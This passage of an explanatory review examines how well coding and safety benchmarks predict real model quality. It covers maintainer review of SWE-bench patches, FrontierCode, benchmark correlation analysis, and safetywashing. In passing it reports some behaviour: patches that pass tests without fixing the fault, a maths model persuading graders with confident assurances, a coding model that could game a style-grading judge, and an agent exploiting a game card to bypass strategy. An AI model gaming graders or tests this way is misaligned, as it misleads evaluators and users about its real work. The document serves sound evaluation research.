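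Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as needlessly long code or style that broke the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the fault, despite passing the tests. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the fault. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate, although many patches that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models.

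METR also estimated the length of tasks each model could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by how long a task would take a person.

| Model | Task length, judged by the tests | Task length, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
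| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first on both measures. GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but is level with the oldest model when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most tasks in Verified are similar in length, and it treats only the large overall exaggeration in the test results as firm. A buyer choosing between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 would still have had reason to look beyond their test scores.

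If developers were improving their models mainly at passing tests, test scores should have risen faster than acceptance. They did, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error is 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and on the scikit-learn tasks it is reversed. The study is therefore strong evidence that scores overstated how many patches maintainers would accept, but only weak evidence that this overstatement was growing.

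METR notes that each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The study covers only one benchmark and one set of agent software, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025. Today's models are much stronger, and their gap could be smaller.

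### One wrongly rejected patch in 27 tasks

Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found a patch that deserved merging for only one of those tasks. This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of the tasks it audited were flawed.

Part of the difference comes from how each group chose its cases. OpenAI started from tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are bound to be common among those. METR did not select its 31 patches at random. They came from a pilot and a later check, and covered only three projects.

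The two groups also counted different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular rejected patch was good enough to merge. Many patches that fail an unfair test would be unacceptable for other reasons.

A rough calculation suggests that the results are compatible. If 16.4% of the tasks in Verified have unfair tests, and a model that scores 58% fails all of those tasks, then unfair tests would contribute to about two-fifths of its failures, or roughly ten of METR's 27 tasks. Maintainers accepted only about two-fifths of the AI patches that passed the tests, so they might have accepted about four of those ten. They accepted one, but in such a small sample the shortfall could easily be due to chance.

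Unfair tests also matter more as models improve. On the same assumption, they would account for about a quarter of the failures of a model that scores 33%, as GPT-4o did in 2024, but 86% of the failures of one that scores 80.9%. So a benchmark can be good enough to measure early progress but nearly useless for comparing the best models two years later.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to design a benchmark that grades patches by whether a maintainer would accept them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, they listed the faults that would make them refuse a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero, and the rest earn points for meeting further criteria,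 such as readable code.

Ordinary tests check whether the patch works. Other checks cover the concerns that METR's maintainers raised. For example, tests written by the model must fail on the original faulty code, since a test that passes on it hasn't detected the fault. A language model grades qualities such as style, and another can adapt the tests when a valid patch merely uses different names, which should prevent failures like the one in pylint. Each task's author also tried to write a bad patch that would pass and a good one that the grader would wrongly reject.

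Four models had scores on both this benchmark and SWE-bench Pro in June 2026.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 4.7% |

The four models rank in the same order on SWE-bench Pro and FrontierCode, even though a large share of SWE-bench Pro was broken and Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private. This suggests that the leading scores on SWE-bench Pro reflected coding ability as well as exposure to the answers. Four models are too few to confirm this, especially as Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 after it changed tests.

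Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, made the standard stricter. The new tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more criteria that a patch must meet to score at all. Many of these criteria concern thoroughness, which means doing what a careful programmer would do without being told. For instance, if a report mentions a fault in one part of the code and the same fault exists in a similar part, the model should fix both.

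| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost | Score on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

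Less than 11 points separated the eight models on the earlier version, and almost 28 points separate them on the new one. The order changed for only 4 of the 28 pairs. Three of those four involve SWE-2, Cognition's own model, which fell from third place to sixth. Its training may have suited the older tasks particularly well, but several models that Cognition didn't build lost nearly as many points or more.

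Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in Cognition's comparison, at 45.5%. A patch that a maintainer would refuse scores zero, and no patch scores more than 100%, so at least 45.5% of the model's attempts must have met all the essential criteria. This figure is much more useful to a buyer than a pass rate on unit tests, provided the criteria still match what maintainers want.

### When mergeability becomes the target

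FrontierCode is already a target for developers. Anthropic cited it when launching Claude Fable 5, in the same month the benchmark appeared, as evidence that the model needs less text to do the same work (*Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*). Models can't memorise the private tasks, but developers can pay other maintainers to write similar ones and train on those.

Much of that training would benefit users, because a model that learns to follow a project's conventions and fix every instance of a fault becomes a better programmer.

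The language model that grades style is probably the weakest point. Rentschler and Roberts's mathematics model learned to persuade its evaluators with confident assurances, and a coding model might likewise learn to write comments or use a layout that the grader scores highly. Such habits would raise its score on every benchmark that uses a similar grader. They could inflate the points for quality more easily than they could make a broken patch pass, because tests of whether the code works are harder to game and a patch that fails them gets no points.

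Private tasks also make it harder for outsiders to find faults in the benchmark. The independent audit of SWE-bench Pro was possible because anyone could read its public tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels version 1.1 "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues say FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors, but in one place they apply the figure only to wrongly accepted patches and in another to all errors. A reader would need to see the graded patches to know which is correct.

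The most direct check would be to repeat METR's study with FrontierCode. Maintainers who had no part in writing the criteria could review passing patches from older and newer models without knowing which were which. If they accepted a smaller share as scores rose, the models would be improving faster at meeting the criteria than at writing good patches. The maintainers would also need to review human-written patches at the same time because, as METR notes, their standards may change as AI agents write and review more code.

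## How much independent information benchmark suites contain

FrontierCode and SWE-bench Pro ranked the same four models in the same order in June 2026, so a buyer who had seen one ranking learned little from the other. Such overlap is common. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) notes that the developers of Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 each reported at least 40 results at launch. But 40 results can easily contain no more information about how models differ than two or three independent results would.

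Principal component analysis gives a way to measure the overlap. The analyst starts with a table of scores, one row per model and one column per test, and rescales each column to a variance of 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If λ is the variance along one component, the effective dimensionality of the set of tests is

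(Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λs add up to the number of tests. If six tests are uncorrelated, every λ is 1 and the effective dimensionality is 36/6 = 6. If they are perfectly correlated, one λ is 6, the others are 0, and the effective dimensionality is 1.

Now suppose every pair of the six tests has a correlation of 0.8. The first component is then an equally weighted sum, with a λ of 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5. The other five components each have a λ of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The squares of the λs add up to 25 + 5 × 0.04 = 25.2, so the effective dimensionality is 36/25.2 = 1.43.

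| Correlation between each pair of tests | Largest λ | Each of the other five | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6.00 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 4.14 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.67 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.43 |
| 0.95 | 5.75 | 0.05 | 1.09 |

If every pair of *k* tests has correlation *r*, the formula simplifies to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²). This looks like the formula for the effective number of tests, but it uses correlations between scores rather than between errors, so a low value can come from a shared ability or a shared error.

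### Six leaderboard scores and 1.7 dimensions

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, calculated the effective dimensionality of 22 benchmarks and suites. Their main case is the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which Hugging Face compared 4,576 models using six tests. The six scores had an effective dimensionality of 1.7.

Two of the tests, BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, ranked models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups of models that Sha and Zhao checked. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, changed it by 0.30, more than removing any other test did.

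Sha and Zhao found that the leaderboard's overall winner depends substantially on which tests it includes. The top model dropped to fourth when they removed MMLU-Pro. When they gave the six tests random weights, a different model won in 38% of trials. The overall leader ranked 441st in mathematics. Tests can correlate highly across thousands of models of very different quality and still rank the best few differently.

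A benchmark's list of topics is a poor guide to its effective dimensionality. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software functions correctly, has 20 categories, but its effective dimensionality was 1.5 across 1,000 questions and 109 models. Scores on simple tasks in Python, Java and JavaScript, for example, had a correlation of 0.84. Sha and Zhao also sorted the 20 categories by correlation and got seven groups. The number of groups can exceed the effective dimensionality because a category with few questions can form its own group while adding little to the variation across all 1,000.

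BigCodeBench has a single label, practical coding, but the highest effective dimensionality of all the benchmarks measured, at about 29. Sha and Zhao found an effective dimensionality of about 18 for 100 of its tasks that use one software library, pandas, and about 19 for 100 tasks spread over seven libraries. Effective dimensionality seems to depend much more on how varied the tasks' demands are than on how varied their subjects are.

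Sha and Zhao warn against reading such figures as a count of abilities, partly because random noise raises them. If 134 agents attempted 500 tasks and a coin toss decided every result, the effective dimensionality would be about 106, compared with 7.9 for the real results on SWE-bench Verified. A high value may therefore mean that a test is broad or that it is unreliable. In BigCodeBench, only about eight components were larger than chance would produce, and when Sha and Zhao split the models into halves, only the first two components were similar in both.

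Noise also explains why effective dimensionality depends on whether it is calculated from individual questions or from subject scores. For MMLU-Pro, it is 6.8 across individual questions but 1.1 across the 14 subject scores. Averaging many questions into a subject score removes most of the luck on single questions, and models then rank almost the same in every subject. The rank correlation between mathematics and physics, for example, was 0.99.

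The statistic also depends on which models are tested. BigCodeBench's figure fell from 29 with 153 models to 7 with 10. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao ranked the models by overall score and moved a window of 500 models up the list. The effective dimensionality was 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 among the strongest. The rise at the top helps buyers because several scores contain more information about the leading models than about those in the upper middle. Sha and Zhao suspect that the figure rises because developers of the strongest models differed more in how they trained them.

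Even the sign of a correlation between two benchmarks can depend on which models are included. Scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (a reasoning test) had a correlation of about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a set of 188 better-known ones. Sha and Zhao attribute this largely to the mix of model sizes, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations were still +0.32 and −0.63 with size held constant. How the 188 models were selected must also matter.

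### Predicting a benchmark from the others

If scores overlap this much, an evaluator should be able to run a few tests and estimate the rest. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest useful set among 54 benchmarks, most designed for agents. They ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, each with two scaffolds, at a cost of more than $300,000. A single component explained most of the variation in scores. After they had selected 12 benchmarks, one at a time, each of the remaining 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of those 12.

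The threshold of 0.7 is generous, because two benchmarks with that rank correlation still put about a quarter of model pairs in opposite orders if scores are roughly normally distributed. The eight models also ranged from GPT-5 nano, a very small model, to Claude Opus 4.6, and a wide range raises correlations, as it did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. So 12 benchmarks are probably enough to estimate roughly where a new model ranks, but a buyer choosing between two similar models could still learn something from the other 42.

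Shi and colleagues also found that hard benchmarks are not necessarily the most informative. The 12 benchmarks they selected ranged from very hard to easy. Scores on FinanceAgent and LabBench, which test specialised financial and laboratory skills, were difficult to predict from other benchmarks. BigCodeBench was hard for the models, but its scores were easy to predict. This is compatible with its high figure in BenchScope, because individual BigCodeBench tasks can separate models in many different ways while the overall scores still rank them much as other benchmarks do.

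Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They found that two numbers per model were enough to reproduce most of the table of scores. A model's scores on five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. For 27 models released after the data used to predict their scores, predictions from five known scores had a median error of 4.8 points.

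A median error of four or five points is small compared with the difference between a weak model and a strong one, but large compared with the gaps between leading models, and half of the errors are larger. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running, since it can show where a model fails or whether the model may have seen the questions. They add that benchmark results influence what developers work on. If the industry stopped running the other 128, developers would have more reason to concentrate on the remaining five. The correlations that justified the choice might then not last, as Goodhart's original remark about statistical regularities suggests.

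For *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues themselves ran 65 models on 109,564 questions, which avoids the inconsistencies in published scores. Their method chooses each question based on the model's previous answers. After only 16 questions, it predicted scores on 112 tasks the model had not attempted, with an average error below 7 points. A version that estimated several abilities for each model predicted better than one that estimated a single ability, so the smaller dimensions of ability contain real information. Their main analysis leaves out reasoning models.

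### Old and new models in one comparison

Benchmark rankings also tend to be similar across subjects. In Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated*, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. These medians correspond to about 80% and 75% of model pairs being ranked in the same order. Results on one test therefore predict results on another only slightly better when both cover the same subject. Some of these correlations are based on only five models with scores on both tests.

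Pooling models from different years inflates such correlations. Suppose six tests measure unrelated skills, so that within one generation of models a high score on one test does not predict the scores on the others. Each test's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points within a generation. The next generation scores 20 points higher on every test, and the analyst pools equal numbers of models from both.

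The gap between generations now adds a variance of 10² = 100 to every test, on top of the 25 within each generation, and a covariance of 100 to every pair of tests. The correlation between any two tests is therefore 100/125 = 0.8, and the effective dimensionality is 1.43, as in the first example. Within either generation, the effective dimensionality would be 6.

Epoch AI warns that its own data have this problem. METR's estimates of how long a task each model can complete cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models released that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

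The pooled correlation reflects a real trend, because newer models have improved at nearly everything. Someone deciding whether to replace a three-year-old model can rely on that. But a buyer choosing between this month's releases needs the correlation among those releases, which may be far lower.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) grouped models by period to see whether agreement between benchmarks is fading. On four older benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Four models can produce at most three components, so even with random scores the largest would explain at least a third of the variance, and usually much more. By then the best models were also close to full marks on some of these tests, so the remaining differences were mostly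 noise. Krakauer suggests that developers have started to specialise. They may well have, but these figures are far too limited to establish it.

### One underlying ability or many separate ones

Release dates explain why pooled scores rise together over time, but not why developers improve at everything at once. That could happen in either of the two worlds Epoch AI describes, the "deep" one, where a single ability raises every score, or the "contingent" one, where developers work on each improvement separately. A company whose work no benchmark covers has good reason to trust high scores only if the deep world is the real one.

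Epoch AI analysed scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounted for about half the variance, which implies an effective dimensionality of up to 4. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the first component accounted for 76%. Every benchmark in Epoch's analysis counted positively towards the first component, as one would expect if it reflected general ability. Epoch filled gaps in its data with the scores of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

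The second component was barely larger than expected from random data, but it had an obvious interpretation. It rose with scores on office tasks, operating a computer and the factory-building game Factorio, and fell with scores on video understanding and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models highest on it were all from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch took this pattern as slight evidence for the contingent picture.

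Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They gave each model one capability number, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α. The predicted score is an S-shaped function of α(*C* − *D*), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, these predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

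Neither finding settles the dispute. A model could have one powerful general ability and still be slightly better at whatever its developer emphasised. One number per model would also fit the results well in the contingent world if developers' budgets differed. If mathematics, coding and law are entirely separate and every developer divides its budget equally among them, the richest developer will lead in all three, and an analyst will find a single strong component that measures budget size.

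A third possibility lies between these two. Psychologists have argued about a general factor in human test scores since Charles Spearman proposed one in 1904, and Krakauer recounts Godfrey Thomson's 1916 reply that such a factor can arise when tests draw on overlapping sets of abilities. If there were 100 small, unrelated skills and each test depended on 60 of them chosen at random, two tests would share 36 skills on average, so their scores would correlate at 36/60 = 0.6 even though no general ability existed. A developer who improved every skill behind one test would also improve the other by 60% as much, through the skills the tests share.

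Some researchers think component analysis is the wrong tool for the question. Researchers on ADELE, a project that starts from a predefined set of abilities, object that the usual benchmark sets are too narrow, with reasoning and mathematics making up most of the one Epoch analysed. They also find one to three underlying abilities hard to reconcile with the fact that language models can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that principal component analysis isn't a testable model of the data. It proposes a harder check, in which the analyst withholds one subtask of BBH, fits the relationship on the lowest 80% of its scores, and tries to predict the highest 20%.

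### Unusual tests and newly popular ones

Scores on a task that no developer has prepared for should rise along with other scores in the deep world but hardly move in the contingent world. Epoch AI suggested looking for such a task, but outsiders rarely know which tasks are unusual for a model whose training data are secret.

Keeping the test secret avoids part of this problem. The benchmark in Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model has to find the single best move in each. Epoch hasn't disclosed which game it is. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at these puzzles, although developers probably didn't train on the game after pretraining. This is weak evidence against the strictest version of the contingent view, because developers do train models to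 reason step by step, and the original game is well known.

Another benchmark, MirrorCode, asks models to rebuild large programs from scratch. Epoch AI has models write each program in two languages, usually Go, which is widely used, and Ada, which has much less training material. Models do nearly as well in the rarer languages. So a model that can program in Go has already learned most of what it needs for Ada, and a developer doesn't have to train it separately for every language.

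A more unusual test uses the board game Earthborne Rangers, in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI chose it because few people play it, so models are unlikely to have memorised how to play. According to Epoch's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models at first improved little with practice and scored far below an expert human. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have scored above the median of the people Epoch paid to play under similar conditions. Astra found a card that let it bypass much of the strategy, a trick the best human player also used. Epoch banned the card, and Astra's published score is from games played without it.

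Customers probably wouldn't pay for this skill, so the improvement is better evidence for the deep view than another coding score would be. But the game still rewards planning over many steps and keeping useful notes, which developers work hard to improve because agents need both. On Thomson's account, an obscure game can draw on many skills that developers have already built into their models.

Correlating these games with Epoch AI's index of general capability would be partly circular, because the index includes both games. Each comparison needs a version of the index that leaves out the game in question.

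Another approach is to track scores as a benchmark becomes popular. Suppose the best score on a newly popular coding test rises from 40% to 62% in a year, while the best score on an obscure test of similar difficulty rises from 40% to 52%. About 12 of the 22 points gained on the popular test would then reflect progress that carries over to other tests, and about 10 would be specific to that test. If the score on the obscure test had risen just as fast, either nobody had prepared for the popular test or the preparation had improved models' coding in general. A buyer could be content in either case.

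The comparison can mislead because, as Epoch suspects, benchmarks attract attention when top models do badly on them. Some of those bad results will come from bad luck or a fixable problem with the format, so the next scores would have been better even if no developer had noticed the test. A fair control would be a test on which models did equally badly but which stayed obscure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues come close to this design by comparing older and newer models, but they didn't build their comparison around a particular test becoming popular.

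### Training on one task and measuring others

Experiments that train a model on one kind of task and test it on others give more direct evidence, because the researchers know what they changed. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) did this for mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and questions about tables. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved substantially after training in other domains. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved little that way and rose mainly after training in the same domain. Within mathematics and code, scores improved most readily on the easier tests.

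The explanation offered for this mixed result is that the models had already learned a great deal about mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so practice at almost any reasoning task helped them use that knowledge. If that is right, ability spreads most easily into areas where developers or the web have already supplied plenty of material. Benchmarks also cover those areas best, so correlations between well-known benchmarks would make progress look more general than it is.

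A model trained on data from all six domains did about as well in each as a model trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. A developer can therefore train a model for many domains at once with little loss of performance in any of them, which the contingent explanation of correlated scores requires.

Other experiments found wider transfer. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that agents trained only on mathematics problems, with a tool for running code, also became good at using the tool for other kinds of reasoning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) measures a different skill, predicting how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. The researchers trained a model only on terminal commands and also tested it on three other environments.

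| Environment | Score before training | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal commands (trained) | 32.8 | 47.0 | 14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 11.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| Calls to outside tools | 53.5 | 58.5 | 5.0 |

On average, scores in the three environments the model wasn't trained on rose about two-thirds as much as in the one it was. The researchers conclude that the model learned something general about how environments react to actions. But it had never practised this kind of prediction before, and the gains in the other environments appeared within the first ten training steps. The model may partly have been learning what sort of answer all four tests required, which would again be training on the test task. A cleaner experiment would first familiarise the model with all four formats, then train it on terminal commands and see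 whether the other scores still rose.

Unfamiliarity with a test can also hide an ability that a model already has. Wang and Heckel found that base models initially did poorly on a benchmark of clinical decisions. After the same kind of practice that the mathematics models received, the base models were about as accurate as human doctors. They had apparently picked up most of the necessary knowledge in pretraining, without a collection of clinical training examples. This somewhat favours the deep view, though a hospital that used a model without that practice would still get the poor performance.

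How far training transfers also depends on how the developer does it. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compared training environments for agents and found that transfer to unfamiliar environments depended on how much information the training environment presented and how much planning it required. Adding small amounts of irrelevant content to what the agents saw improved their performance in other domains. A developer can therefore choose to train for breadth, but a launch table of familiar benchmarks will show little of the benefit.

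## Safety evaluations that share judges and targets

Developers also publish the results of safety tests, which cover truthfulness, bias and resistance to misuse, among other things. Eight safety tests can share an error as easily as eight coding tests can. A regulator who sees a model do well on all eight may still feel reassured, because their names suggest eight different dangers. A wrong conclusion about safety usually does more harm than one about coding ability.

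### Safety scores that track general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety tests measured anything beyond general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They used each model's score on the first principal component, which explained 70.8% of the variance, as its capability score. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' results on each safety test, reversing results where necessary so that a higher number always meant a safer model.

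| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising strong models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
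| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

As a guide to which correlations were high, Ren and colleagues pointed out that two ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. That figure is too low a standard for correlations with the capability score, which combines twelve benchmarks and is less noisy than any one of them. If the score explains 70.8% of their variance, a typical ordinary benchmark has a correlation of about √0.708 = 0.84 with it. QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA exceeded 0.84 or came very close, so they followed general ability about as closely as tests designed to measure it. Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues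 counted as a test of alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of only 0.62 with the score.

A test's name was a poor guide to whether its scores correlated with capability. AdvGLUE adds typos and misleading rewording to an older set of language questions to test robustness. Its correlation with capability was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the original questions, so the changes had not made it a test of something else. Jailbreak tests, also classed as robustness tests, had weak negative correlations. Ren and colleagues suggest that knowing what is ethical tends to improve with capability, while behaving ethically may not, but they warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring.

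Even the choice of formula can affect which model appears better calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), where lower is better. A model that is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% confidence is well calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 100% confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.05 because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Across the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with performance on the Brier score, but only 0.20 with performance on a measure that keeps just the calibration part.

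Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. One of their cases involves BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions are ambiguous, and a biased model will answer them with a stereotype. Others include enough information to settle the answer, and BBQ's creators added these only for comparison. But Google DeepMind reported results on the unambiguous questions as a safety measure, even though scores on them had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

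A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. A hospital benefits when a model repeats fewer misconceptions, even if the improvement came from a larger training budget. But a regulator can't take the improvement as a sign that the developer worked on safety, or count high scores on ETHICS, TruthfulQA and QuALITY as three independent pieces of evidence. If the regulator wants to know how a model will behave when it has a reason to cause harm, general ability is a source of error that all three tests share. The increase in ability that raises those scores also gives the model more knowledge about weapons.

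A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety test is good either. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a test decided by coin tosses would also have one. With 26 models, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations above roughly 0.39 or below −0.39, so the correlation of −0.28 for GCG doesn't show that more capable models were easier to jailbreak.

These correlations describe models from the time of Llama 3, and a developer could change them, for example by training specifically against sycophancy. Later work supports at least one of the classifications. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was partly meant for research on how people could supervise models that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 and classified GPQA as a capability benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos have since used its Diamond subset as one of five benchmarks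 from which they predicted most other scores.

### A broad safety trait or common minor faults

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (June 2026), OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll found that a very simple safety test ranked newer models almost exactly as an elaborate one did. The simple test used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to make public. The researchers had 15 models from four companies write a new final reply to each of 10,000 of these conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, without a list of faults to look for, then flagged any reply containing behaviour it considered misaligned. A model's score was the share of its replies that were flagged.

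The elaborate test was Petri, a tool from Anthropic that generates long conversations designed to draw out dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the user or undermining human oversight. Across the eleven models with results from both methods, the rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. If there were no ties, these figures imply that one model moved two places between the rankings, two moved one place, and the other eight didn't move.

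Sheahan and Carroll took the Petri results from a published chart and inferred the identities of unlabelled models from their release dates. Any mistakes would probably have lowered the agreement, so they are unlikely to explain it.

About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. A model has very little chance to undermine human oversight when replying to a greeting, so it is odd that such conversations could be used to rank models by how dangerously they behave.

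Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is correct. Models may have a broad safety trait, so a model that handles ordinary requests badly is also more likely to deceive people when much is at stake. WildChat would then be a cheap way to learn about severe misbehaviour. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend heavily on common minor faults, such as inventing facts, following instructions too readily or refusing harmless requests. Both methods would then measure roughly the same everyday quality, and their agreement would be weak evidence about severe misbehaviour.

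To see how the second explanation could work, suppose an audit reports the share of conversations in which a model does anything wrong.

| Model | Minor faults | Severe faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| B | 12% | 3% | 15% |

Model B commits three times as many severe faults as Model A, but it looks safer on the total. It would also look safer in a set of everyday conversations that brought out only the minor faults.

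Petri's results for each type of behaviour would help decide between the explanations. An evaluator could rank the models separately by severe faults and by minor faults, then compare each ranking with the one from WildChat. Close agreement between the severe-fault ranking and WildChat's would support the broad trait. If only the minor-fault ranking matched, the second explanation would look more likely.

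The evaluator would need a very large number of audits for this. A model that deceives the user in one conversation out of 500 will average about two deceptive conversations per 1,000, but any given 1,000 could easily include four or none. A ranking based on such small counts would mostly reflect chance. Its low correlation with WildChat could look like evidence for the second explanation even if the first were true.

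An experiment on a single model would avoid some of these problems. A developer could train the model to invent fewer facts and refuse fewer harmless requests, then run Petri again. If the overall score improved but the model deceived people as often as before, the score would evidently depend on those minor faults.

Release dates could also explain part of the agreement. Both methods show models becoming better aligned over time, and as the last section described, pooling several generations of models can produce a high correlation between tests of unrelated skills. Repeating the comparison among models released within a few months of each other would be more informative, but 11 models are too few to divide this way.

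Sheahan and Carroll have separate evidence that WildChat is a useful test of everyday behaviour, since it roughly predicted how often OpenAI's models showed various ordinary faults in real use. Both explanations are consistent with this.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

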